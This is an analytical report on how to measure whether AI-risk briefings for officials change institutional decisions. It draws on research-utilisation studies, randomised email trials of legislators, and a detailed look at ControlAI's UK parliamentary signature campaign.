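# Measuring whether AI risk education changes institutional decisions

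## What it takes to show that a briefing changed a decision

Advocacy groups, think tanks, universities and AI companies all run briefing programmes, which teach officials or company leaders about the risks of artificial intelligence through meetings, seminars, courses, memos or emails. The risks range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems that escape their developers' control. Most programmes aim to bring about a law, a rule or a change in what a company does, but their organisers usually report how many meetings they held, who came, who signed and what press coverage they received. Evaluating such a programme means finding out whether an institution made a decision that it would not otherwise have made. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in policy fields other than AI.

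In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held the first in a series of AI Insight Forums between senators and outside experts. More than 60 senators came, The Hill reported, and the 22-person panel included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Schumer cited the turnout as a sign of broad interest and said that everyone in the room had raised a hand in favour of regulation, but the participants reached no clear consensus on what the regulation should be. Eight months later the organisers published a roadmap for future bills, which was not itself legislation, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Senate unveils long-anticipated AI roadmap* (2024) noted.

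A phone call can change a bill without anyone listing the call as an event. For example, an analyst might tell a legislative aide that a draft definition would cover university laboratories, and the next draft might exempt academic research. Something similar happened in Tennessee in 2026, when amendments to an AI safety bill added revenue thresholds, a narrower definition of catastrophic risk and an exemption for academic research. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, told a state council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text incorporated its feedback. However, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* could not identify which amendments came from the White House.

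### From briefing to implementation

Several steps lie between a briefing and a change in how an institution behaves, and a programme can stall at any of them.

| Link | What has to happen | One observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The briefing takes place | An attendance list with names and roles |
| Attention | The official, or an aide, takes it in | An unprompted follow-up question |
| Understanding | They can explain the risk and the proposed remedy | Correct answers on a short test some weeks later |
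| Belief | They think the risk serious enough to act on | A higher rating in a confidential survey than similar colleagues give who had no briefing |
| Public position | They commit themselves where others can see it | A speech, a signature or a co-sponsorship |
| Decision | The institution makes a binding or costly choice | A vote, a clause, a rule, a budget line or a delayed product release |
| Implementation | People do what the decision requires | An audit that takes place, or a fine that a company pays |

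Only the decision row is a decision outcome. The rows above it are intermediate outcomes, which may lead to a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links from attention to decision holds half the time when the one before it has held. One briefing in 32 would then lead to a decision. If institutions carried out half of those decisions, only one briefing in 64 would lead to a decision that was carried out. Many people can therefore attend briefings that have no effect.

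People can also skip links. An aide who understands a drafting point can change a clause while the elected member's beliefs about AI stay the same, and a member can sign a letter to please a constituent without reading it. Evidence of one link is therefore weak evidence of the others. At the last link, compliance can be minimal. California's AI transparency law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), xAI complies with a bare document that describes its practices in cursory terms.

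### The missing comparison

The effect of a briefing is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the briefing and Y₀, the counterfactual, is the outcome without it. No one can observe both. Suppose the outcome is whether a bill contains an audit requirement, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a group briefs the sponsor and the requirement appears, Y₁ = 1, but the briefing changed the bill only if Y₀ = 0. With many officials, an evaluator can randomly choose whom to brief and use the others to estimate Y₀. A single bill has no comparison group, so the evaluator has to argue from detailed evidence about how the bill came to be.

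The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Suppose a group had briefed Trahan's office in March and recommended this requirement. Trahan has written that she supported the bill because of the April announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's SB 53. The requirement could therefore easily have been in the draft without the briefing, in which case Y₀ would also be 1.

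Claims of influence also differ in strength, and programmes tend to slide between them.

- A sole cause produces the decision with no help from anything else. In a legislature this is almost never true, since other people at least had to vote.
- A necessary cause is one without which the decision would not have happened. It may have needed plenty of help.
- A contributing cause did some of the work, though the decision might have come about without it.

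Suppose two organisations give the same aide the same amendment in the same week, and the aide adopts it. The amendment would still have gone in if only one of them had proposed it, but not if neither had. Neither organisation was necessary, so a test that removes one at a time would give each a score of zero, even though both contributed.

It helps to specify which feature of the decision the briefing may have changed. For example, without the briefing, a law might still have passed but lacked a particular clause, or it might have passed a year later.

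### Three ways to use information

Much of the thinking about what officials do with information goes back to Carol Weiss of Harvard, who studied the use of social science research in government. Instrumental use means taking information and making a decision with it. Conceptual use means that the information changes how an official understands an issue, with no particular decision attached. Tactical use means defending a position already held. (Weiss's own terms were a little different: "political" for the defence of a settled position, and "tactical" for such moves as pointing to ongoing research in order to deflect criticism.)

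*Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) reports interviews with 155 senior people in federal, state and local mental health agencies in the United States, who were asked whether they consciously used social science research in making decisions. Eleven per cent said never, 22% said not consciously, and 10% said yes but could not say how. Another 50% described general purposes such as keeping up with the field. Only 7% described a specific use, although the interviewers pressed respondents for one to the point of "nagging". One of them, a federal official, said data on outpatient treatment of alcoholism had shifted their institute's emphasis away from inpatient care.

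The 7% is the share of officials who could describe a case, not a success rate for studies, let alone for briefings on AI. But Weiss added that instances become "rarer still" if the research must also have changed the decision from what it would have been. That condition applies to any claim that a briefing changed a law.

Many of the officials were sure that research had shaped their thinking, and Weiss believed them. They could not say when or through which study, because they had merged the research with conversations, television, programme records and their own experience. When interviewers asked them to name a useful study, 72% did, but some simply took a title off the bookshelf. Programmes that send attenders a questionnaire asking what influenced them risk getting similarly unreliable answers.

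Decisions were also hard to identify. In trial interviews, a question about the kinds of decisions officials made caused so much discomfort that the team dropped it. The officials were bureau chiefs and division directors, yet many did not think they decided anything. They advised, drafted, commented and passed papers on, and policy built up from small steps in many offices. If no one can date when an idea arrived or when a decision was made, a follow-up six months after a briefing may well miss a real effect. It also becomes easy to defend a programme that had no effect by saying that its influence will show in time. A programme aimed at conceptual change can guard against this by recording beforehand how officials describe the problem and which remedies they name, and by stating what a changed description would look like.

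Instrumental use, in which research directly changes a decision, requires several conditions to hold at once. Weiss listed them in a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, fit the circumstances, arrive while those people are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. The list works reasonably well as a screen, because a programme that claims to have changed a decision directly when most of these conditions were absent needs unusually good evidence.

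In the US Congress, tactical use of science appears to dominate. *Science communication in Congress* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 58 staff members who handled energy, natural resources and science, and a survey of 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress as fellows. Participants described the main issues they worked on, whether their office already had a position, and what they used scientific information for. Using it to support an established position counts as "strategic", and using it to form a new one as "substantive". Staff use was strategic 73% of the time and substantive 19%, and fellows' use 68% and 18%, according to *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics. Akerlof gave a rounder 70/30 split for staff in a conference talk, reported in *Comparing Scientists' and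 Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress* (Azma, 2024).

The fellows' result is more telling. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* explains that the researchers had expected people with scientific training to do more substantive work, but the fellows did not. They had less trouble finding and handling the science, but used it in almost the same proportions as everyone else. A half-hour briefing probably won't change those proportions if a year of working in Congress with an advanced degree does not.

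Tactical use can look like success at nearly every link between briefing and decision. An office that already favours AI audits will attend a briefing on audits, quote it in a press release and co-sponsor a bill it would have co-sponsored anyway. An evaluator therefore needs to know what position the office held before the briefing. Tactical use can still have an effect, because a member with better arguments may win over colleagues. The evaluator should look for that effect in the colleagues' votes.

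The congressional study sorted uses by whether the office had already taken a position, so even a "substantive" use shows only that influence was possible, not that it occurred. The figures also come from energy and natural resources, which are among the most polarised subjects in Congress. *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), a later article on the same research by a member of the team, suggests that new technical issues that are not yet polarised offer more room for substantive use. Parts of AI policy may still fit that description.

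### How legislatures, regulators and companies decide

A bill has to pass a committee, a vote of the full chamber, usually a second chamber, and often a president or governor, and whoever controls any one of those stages can block it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate struck it out on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*). A group that had briefed House members against the moratorium could have persuaded none of them, and the moratorium would still have failed.

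A legislature's successive drafts, named amendments, roll-call votes and hearing transcripts show what changed but seldom why, because aides rarely write down their reasons for choosing a phrase. The office that receives a briefing also may not be the one that matters. Sheril Kirshenbaum's *"R&D" Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025) reports that congressional staff told her guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists takes precedence over expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

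Regulators work within powers a legislature has given them. Typically staff draft a rule, the agency publishes it for comment, and the head of the agency signs a final version with reasons attached. The agency head can stop the rule. Depending on the country, a central government reviewer, a court or the legislature can also stop it. The drafts, comments and final text make an unusually full record, but it often begins only after staff have settled the main choices among themselves.

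In a company, a chief executive and a few colleagues can make a decision in an afternoon, though the board can overrule or replace them. They do not have to explain it to outsiders unless a law or contract requires it. The public sees safety policies, securities filings and release dates, but minutes and internal messages mostly surface through lawsuits, leaks and whistleblowers. An executive who quietly postpones a product after a briefing may leave no public trace. Weiss's evidence comes from public agencies, and there is no strong reason to assume that companies absorb information in the same way.

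### Why AI is a hard case

No statistical method can show much here, because there are too few decisions to study. More than 100 AI bills became law across 38 US states in 2025, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), but they cover matters such as deepfakes, data privacy and automated hiring. In July 2026, Bullock surveyed state laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models and found three, in California, New York and Illinois.

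An outside event can make it hard to tell whether a briefing changed a decision. In July 2026 sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency that grew out of the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models, following an incident that involved OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If an organisation had briefed his office on containment that spring, the incident would still be the more obvious cause of the new language. The briefing could also have contributed, if it was the reason the office chose containment over some other remedy. A containment draft dating from before the incident would greatly strengthen the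 organisation's claim to have influenced the decision.

Officials also hear from many people at once. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass AI safety legislation. Some well-funded opponents also run their own briefing programmes. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they spent three days touring, dining and talking with executives of Google, Nvidia, Dell and other technology firms. Shaw reports that four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan unveiled their draft, which would bar states from adopting new AI regulation for three years, as the industry had wanted.

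The timing establishes very little, even though it looks damning. A 269-page draft takes more than four days to write, and Obernolte had supported a moratorium on state laws the summer before. The draft also requires outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the trade association and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. An AI safety group that claims credit for a clause because it held a briefing the week before is making the same argument and should face the same objections.

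When a provision faces opposition, a briefing can also succeed by preventing a change. If industry lobbyists want to delete an audit requirement and a briefing persuades the sponsor to keep it, the text stays the same, and an evaluator who looks only for changed wording will miss the effect.

A briefing can change a decision without improving it. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for advanced AI proposed so far, but also "net-negative as written", because it would override so many state laws. The narrower definitions in Tennessee's bill may have made it workable, or may have exempted risky developers. A group that got the audit section into the federal draft and a lobbyist who got the bar on state laws into it could both truthfully report that they had changed the text. Whether the public would benefit depends on the combined effect of the two provisions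 and on how well the agency in charge would run the audits.

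## Measuring attention, knowledge and belief

Briefing programmes mostly measure intermediate outcomes soon after the briefing, such as who opened the email, who came, what they wrote on the feedback form and perhaps whether they later mentioned AI in public. Companies that train their staff have long measured similar things. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training, set out four levels for evaluating a course. Reaction is whether the trainees liked it. Learning is the knowledge, skills or beliefs they acquired. Behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are what the organisation gains.

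| Measure | Kirkpatrick's level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, clicks, attendance | None | Whether anyone took in the material |
| Satisfaction form | Reaction | Whether they learned anything |
| Knowledge test | Learning | Whether they think the risk matters |
| Stated concern | Learning | Whether they will act on it, and in which direction |
| Public statement or signature | Behaviour | Whether a decision follows |
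| Vote, clause or rule | Results | Whether the briefing had anything to do with it |

Learning is a much less certain guide to behaviour for officials than for the employees Kirkpatrick had in mind. A firm that teaches machinists a safer way to cut steel can order them to use it, so a machinist who passes the test will probably work differently. A legislator who passes a test on AI risk may still vote against a bill to reduce that risk, because party leaders, constituents or a general dislike of regulation matter more.

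### Opens, clicks and attendance

Email is the cheapest kind of briefing and the easiest to track. The sender hides a one-pixel image that loads when someone opens the message, and gives each recipient a unique link. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) used both methods to track emails sent to US state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. The first email reached 6,509 legislators. Of these, 1,220 opened it, 208 clicked through to a one-page policy brief, and 16 asked to consult the researcher. The counts are imprecise because some mail systems block the tracking. The team also could not tell whether the legislator or an aide had opened the message.

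The researchers randomly assigned each state to one of three versions of an email. The version that advertised economic evidence in its subject line had an open rate of 22.8%, compared with 14.9% for a version that offered only local data. But the click rates were almost identical, at 3.3% and 3.2%. If the team had measured only opens, it would have reported that economic evidence interests legislators, when it had only found a more effective subject line. Even the difference in opens was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the tendency of legislators in the same state to behave alike.

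Democrats clicked at about twice the rate of Republicans (4.5% versus 2.1%). They had also already introduced, co-sponsored and voted for more bills on the subject, so clicks partly reflect prior agreement.

The largest test of this kind on AI is a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, which was nearly all of them. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. The messages combined three types of content with two ways of framing AI:

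- A narrative told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- Expert information gave neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- The control message described the think tank and linked to its website.
- Each type came in a version that emphasised technological and economic competition and a version that emphasised ethical and social implications.

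All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. These effects were statistically about equal. That surprised the researchers, because so much effort in AI policy goes into giving officials more technical expertise. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

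This is good evidence about how to get a state legislator's attention, at least before the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made AI a routine subject. It is not evidence about policy, because the experiment did not measure whether anyone learned anything, changed their mind, introduced a bill or voted differently. In their own article for a general audience, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment did not measure persuasion. Every office received an email, so the experiment also cannot show how contacting an office compares with not contacting it. The links led to different things, and people may be more willing to click on a story or a fact sheet than on the home page of an organisation they have never heard of.

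Percentage increases in engagement also sound larger than they are. If 3% of offices would have clicked anyway, a 34% increase raises the figure to about 4%, an increase of one office in every hundred.

Penn State's *Advancing relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) reports four other randomised email trials, in which putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to members of the relevant committee most often improved engagement. The same university's team later ran five trials of emails on substance use, described in Brennen's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (2025). Recipients clicked more often when senders told a story of their own, but telling someone else's story did not help and sometimes reduced engagement.

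Programmes should be careful about using such results to choose their content, because a message that attracts clicks can also reduce support for a policy. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* reports a test of messages about public investment in childcare, in which stories could weaken state legislators' support. In a survey experiment by Purtle and colleagues, also on childcare, stories raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. A programme that compared two AI emails by their click rates could easily pick the one that lowers support for its bill among legislators in one party.

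### Satisfaction forms and knowledge tests

Organisers usually hand out a feedback form at the end of a briefing, and the scores are usually high. One reason is courtesy bias, the tendency to give the answer that will please whoever is asking. An aide who has just had lunch provided by the organisers, and may want their help with an amendment next month, has little reason to write that the session wasn't useful. The same bias affects questions such as "Are you now more concerned about AI risk?", where it is obvious which answer the organisers want.

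Randomly choosing whom to brief does not remove courtesy bias, because only the people who attended have a host to please. A separate organisation can reduce this bias by sending the questions some weeks later, in a survey on several technology issues that also goes to officials who had no briefing. Respondents then have no particular reason to connect the questions with the briefing.

Missing answers can distort the results even more. Suppose 200 officials attend a series of briefings, 60 return the form, and 54 of those say the briefings changed their view. The programme can truthfully report that 90% of respondents changed their view. But the figure for everyone who attended could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the other 140 changed their view, to 97%, if all of them did. The form alone cannot narrow that range. Those who responded were probably keener than the rest, which suggests that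 the true figure is well below 90%.

A knowledge test is harder to answer out of politeness, but its scores still need to be corrected for guessing. On a question with four options, people who don't know the answer will be right about a quarter of the time. If a share *s* of the answers is correct and everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, the share who knew it is (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75. A score of 40% therefore means that about 20% knew the answer.

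A test of knowledge also needs questions with correct answers that supporters and opponents of the bill would both accept. For example, an official deciding on an audit requirement needs to know whether the draft lets a developer choose its own auditor. A question about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe has no such answer, so an official who repeats the figure from the briefing shows only that they remember it.

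Courses for officials suit such tests because they last long enough to teach something. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026) is the booklet for a three-day course that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI scheduled for August 2026. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy began a forum for state legislators and their staff in September 2025. Kshirsagar (2025) announced it in *The State AI Policy Forum*, explaining that legislators need evidence on what AI systems do and which policy approaches might work, but mostly hear from industry lobbyists and advocacy groups. The booklet and the announcement describe what the organisers offered, so they cover only the delivery stage of the chain from briefing to implementation. But a test could check whether the Princeton forum achieves its aim. The organisers could ask participants what a given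 AI system can do, or what happened where a state tried a given rule, and put the same questions to legislators who had not yet attended. They would need to repeat the test some months later, since almost anyone can remember a lecture the same day.

### Whether officials change their minds

In a national survey experiment with state and local officials in the United States, the political scientist Nathan Lee tested the pessimistic view that politicians only accept evidence that suits them. Lee showed the officials established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence with both kinds of findings.

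This is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials, but it has limits. A survey shows one person a clear finding and immediately asks a question about it. The respondent doesn't hear a different finding from a lobbyist before answering, and the answer has no consequences. Lee also used settled findings, whereas experts disagree about many of the risks that AI briefings cover.

The messenger may also matter. In an online experiment connected with a trial of policy briefs, Rey-Biel found that ideological alignment did affect how people updated their beliefs about whether a recommended policy works. An AI safety group whose politics an office distrusts should probably not expect the response that Lee found.

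Changing one belief can also change others. Briscese and List showed policymakers the results of a large field experiment in which incentives to open college savings accounts had not worked. The policymakers had been too optimistic about the incentives and lowered their estimates, but they also became less keen on running experiments. Something similar could happen with AI. An official briefed on how unreliable current safety tests are might conclude that better tests are needed, or that testing is pointless. A survey that measures only whether the official is more concerned would record the same success in either case.

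Concern is also a vague measure because it doesn't show which policies legislators want. A legislator who worries about losing to China may want fewer rules for AI developers, while one who worries about losing control of AI systems may want more, yet both will tick "very concerned about AI". A useful survey therefore asks about specific remedies, ideally those in bills the legislature is considering.

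Many programmes survey officials before and after a briefing and report the difference as their effect. This assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, which in AI policy is rarely true. Say that 40% of officials were concerned before a briefing and 60% were concerned two months later, but in between an AI model broke into a hospital's computers. If concern among similar officials who had no briefing rose from 40% to 55%, the briefing accounts for 5 points of the 20-point rise:

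(60 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 5

Even without a dramatic incident, a before-and-after survey tends to overstate the programme's effect. Officials often sign up for a course on AI because they are already becoming interested in it, and their interest might have kept growing without the course.

Effects also fade. An official who leaves a seminar worried about AI-assisted bioweapons goes back to working on other issues, such as school funding. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, so legislators briefed in June may have to wait until the following January to act. The survey should take place at the time of the decision, because that is when the level of concern matters. Surveying this late means the evaluator has to track who stops replying. The officials who answer a third questionnaire are likely to be those who still care, which makes the fading look smaller than it was.

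Getting enough legislators to answer a survey is difficult. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* drew on four case studies of debates on AI laws and survey answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, less than 2% of the country's roughly 7,400. A sample of that size can help explain how legislators think about AI, but it would be a poor basis for detecting a modest change in opinion, especially if the legislators most interested in AI were the most likely to reply. Purtle and colleagues cite the growing difficulty of surveying state legislators as a reason for tracking emails instead.

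### What officials say in public

Public statements avoid some of these problems. Nobody has to fill in a form, and the evaluator can collect the same record for every official, including those who never heard of the programme. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), the best-known trial to use them, comes from public health. It tested SCOPE, a programme in which researchers wrote short fact sheets on topics that legislative staff had asked about and, under their own names, emailed them to state legislators. Each fact sheet led on average to about two substantive exchanges, such as a meeting or a request to testify.

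The team randomly assigned legislators who sat on health committees, 3,034 to the programme and 1,016 to a control group. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, it sent each legislator in the programme up to 75 emails, with copies to their staff, and sent the controls nothing. It then searched both groups' social media posts about COVID for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "evidence-based" or "data shows". Legislators in the programme produced 24% more posts containing such language than the controls. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. In the year before the trial, the two groups had used similar amounts of research language in their posts about health.

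In absolute terms the effect was small. Over 16 months, legislators in the programme averaged 1.59 such posts and those in the control group averaged 1.36, and about 70% of all the legislators had none. Scott and colleagues estimate that the programme produced 789 additional posts. If every legislator in the programme received all 75 emails, that is one additional post for about every 290 emails, excluding copies to staff. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, because legislators share offices and aides, so some of the fact sheets probably reached the control group.

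The posts are harder to interpret. Most of them counted because they mentioned a concept from research, such as "risk factors" or "disparities", and the team chose these concepts to match the content of the fact sheets. A legislator could therefore raise their score by repeating terms from an email without using the research. There were too many posts for the team to check whether they were accurate or how they used the evidence. Congressional interviews by Akerlof and colleagues suggest that legislators may have used much of the evidence to defend positions they already held.

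One type of post, about creating or sharing new knowledge (for example, by conducting a study), became rarer. The abstract reports a 31% fall, but the results give a rate ratio of 0.31, which means the programme group posted at 31% of the control group's rate, a fall of 69%. Such posts were very rare in both groups, averaging 0.05 per legislator in the programme and 0.08 in the control group. This was also one of several secondary analyses, so the result might be a fluke. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who received plenty of research may have felt less need for more. That would fit with Briscese and List's result, and it is relevant to any AI programme that ends its briefings by asking for more research funding.

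Results of this type depend heavily on the search terms. After emailing legislators about child maltreatment, Purtle and colleagues also searched the legislators' posts and newsletters. Legislators who received the economic evidence were more likely to use general terms such as "child abuse" than those who received only local data, but much less likely than either of the other groups to use the technical term "adverse childhood experiences". Combining both sets of terms showed no effect. An evaluator who chose the terms after seeing the data could have reported a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect.

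An evaluation of AI briefings could have the same problem with terms such as "frontier model" or "catastrophic risk". It would be better to choose the list of terms beforehand, include words that the briefing does not use, and have people who do not know which officials were in the programme read a sample of the posts. These readers could record whether each post is accurate and whether it supports a specific measure.

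### How little a rise in concern may be worth

Suppose a briefing programme raises the share of legislators who are concerned about AI risk from 40% to 60%, and a comparison group shows that the briefing caused the whole increase. Suppose also that 30% of concerned legislators back an AI safety bill, compared with 20% of the others. In a chamber of 100 members, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Concerned members | Backers among them | Other members | Backers among them | Total backers |
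|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the briefing | 40 | 12 | 60 | 12 | 24 |
| With the briefing | 60 | 18 | 40 | 8 | 26 |

Support for the bill rises by 2 percentage points. In general, the change in support equals the change in concern multiplied by the gap in support between people who are concerned and people who are not. Here, that is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.

Even this is a high estimate, because it assumes that concern causes the whole gap in support. Members of one party may be more likely both to worry about AI and to support regulation of any industry. If party accounts for half of the gap, making a member concerned raises their chance of backing the bill by only 5 points, and the briefing adds one backer instead of two. If half of the new concern has also faded by the time of the vote, the briefing adds half a backer on average.

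The same numbers help explain why programmes prefer to report concern. Under the usual standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), an evaluator could detect a rise from 40% to 60% with about 95 officials in each group. Detecting a rise from 24% to 26% would take more than 7,000 in each group, which in total is about twice the number of state legislators in the United States.

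The calculation might be too pessimistic for two reasons. It treats all members alike, but a change of mind matters more in a committee chair, who can decide whether a bill gets a vote. It also counts only the effect of making people more concerned, so it leaves out any aide who fixes a clause without becoming more worried about AI. Where the evaluator can observe bills, votes or adopted policies, as in some randomised trials, it is better to measure the effect on them directly than to infer it from a survey.

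## Counting signatures, debates and amendments in the UK Parliament

The best-documented AI risk briefing programme is a campaign that ControlAI, a nonprofit, has run in the UK since December 2024. ControlAI wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI more capable than any human. By May 2026 it had collected signatures from 125 politicians, the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction, and an MP working with the campaign had proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems. These are all intermediate outcomes, and each could have happened without the briefings.

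### From first contact to Parliament

ControlAI's UK campaign has five steps. Staff contact politicians they do not know, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak out publicly and to act in Parliament, for instance by proposing an amendment. According to a summary of ControlAI's impact report by Andrea (2026), who works there, staff began by contacting every lawmaker.

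The most detailed figures come from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, which compares the campaign with eight others. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held over 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office. It employed between 9 and 15 people, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in devolved legislatures and cannot vote on Westminster bills.

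ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. UK subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The campaign plausibly contributed to the two Lords debates because, according to Andrea, hardly anyone else was raising extinction with lawmakers when it started. An evaluator could test this by checking which peers asked for the debates and whether they had met ControlAI beforehand. Debates of this kind air an issue and get a reply from a minister, but they do not decide anything.

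### What the signatories agreed to

Signatories acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI helps growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They say the UK can gain AI's benefits and limit its risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

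The sentence about national security is a real commitment, and few politicians anywhere had said anything like it in 2024. The rest is easier to sign because the first sentence reports what other people have said, and in the last, signatories ask the government to do something it has already promised. Labour MPs can therefore sign without opposing their leaders. The statement does not name a bill, set a deadline, commit anyone to a vote or call for ControlAI's ultimate goal, a ban on superintelligence.

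How signatories respond when the campaign asks for more is a better guide to their commitment. About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May 2026, and 12 MPs put their names to the emergency shutdown power, the one concrete legal text the campaign had helped to write. At most, then, about a quarter of the signatories supported it. The others may not have been asked, and an evaluator should find out whether they were.

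### What the 48.5% leaves out

lgonza estimates that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. This figure sensibly excludes anyone who signed by email, or in person before the meeting started, because the meeting could not have caused those signatures. Other ways of calculating the rate from the same data give very different results.

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
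|---|---|---|
| All 125 signatories, divided by 160 meetings | 78% | Very little, since some signatories had no meeting |
| Uncommitted politicians who signed after a meeting, divided by all uncommitted politicians who had one | 48.5% | How often a willing listener signs |
| The 93 Westminster signatories, divided by about 1,400 members of both houses | 6.6% | How much of Parliament has signed |

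lgonza puts the share of all parliamentarians who signed at 8.9%. That appears to count the signatories from devolved legislatures but to divide by the membership of Westminster alone.

The 48.5% signing rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet. Those who give half an hour to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Applying the rate to everyone at Westminster would give about 680 signatures, which is not a reasonable estimate.

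Some of those who signed after a meeting would also have signed without one. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different uncommitted politician, the signing rate would account for about 78 signatures. The other 47 signatories, more than a third of the total, must then have signed some other way, so a request alone is sometimes enough. Suppose that 20% of the politicians who accepted a meeting would have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the statement and a list of colleagues who supported it. The meetings would then have raised the signing rate by about 28 percentage points rather than 48. ControlAI could measure this by sending the statement to a randomly chosen group of these politicians before meeting them.

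A conversion rate also needs a fixed period, such as three months after the meeting. Without one, politicians briefed last week who haven't signed yet count as refusals, while those briefed a year ago have had many more chances to sign.

Signing has also slowed, which the average does not show. ControlAI had more than 110 signatories by the end of January 2026, or about eight a month, but gained at most 15 more by early May, or about five a month. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed the shutdown power, still put the number at "over 125" that summer in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for The House magazine. A slowdown is normal because the keenest people sign first, but estimates of what the next hundred meetings will yield should use the recent rate rather than the average since the start.

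### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data on its own campaign and had the chance to comment on the draft. The authors declare all of this and ask readers for criticism. Their conclusion is that ControlAI's recruitment speed was at or near the top of the set, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

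Three of the eight campaigns allow a reasonably direct comparison. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill. The People's Pledge campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth from 2005, asked MPs to sign an early day motion, which formally records an opinion but almost never leads to a vote. The monthly rates below are calculated from the figures in the comparison.

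| Campaign | Signatories | Period | All signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 9.8 |

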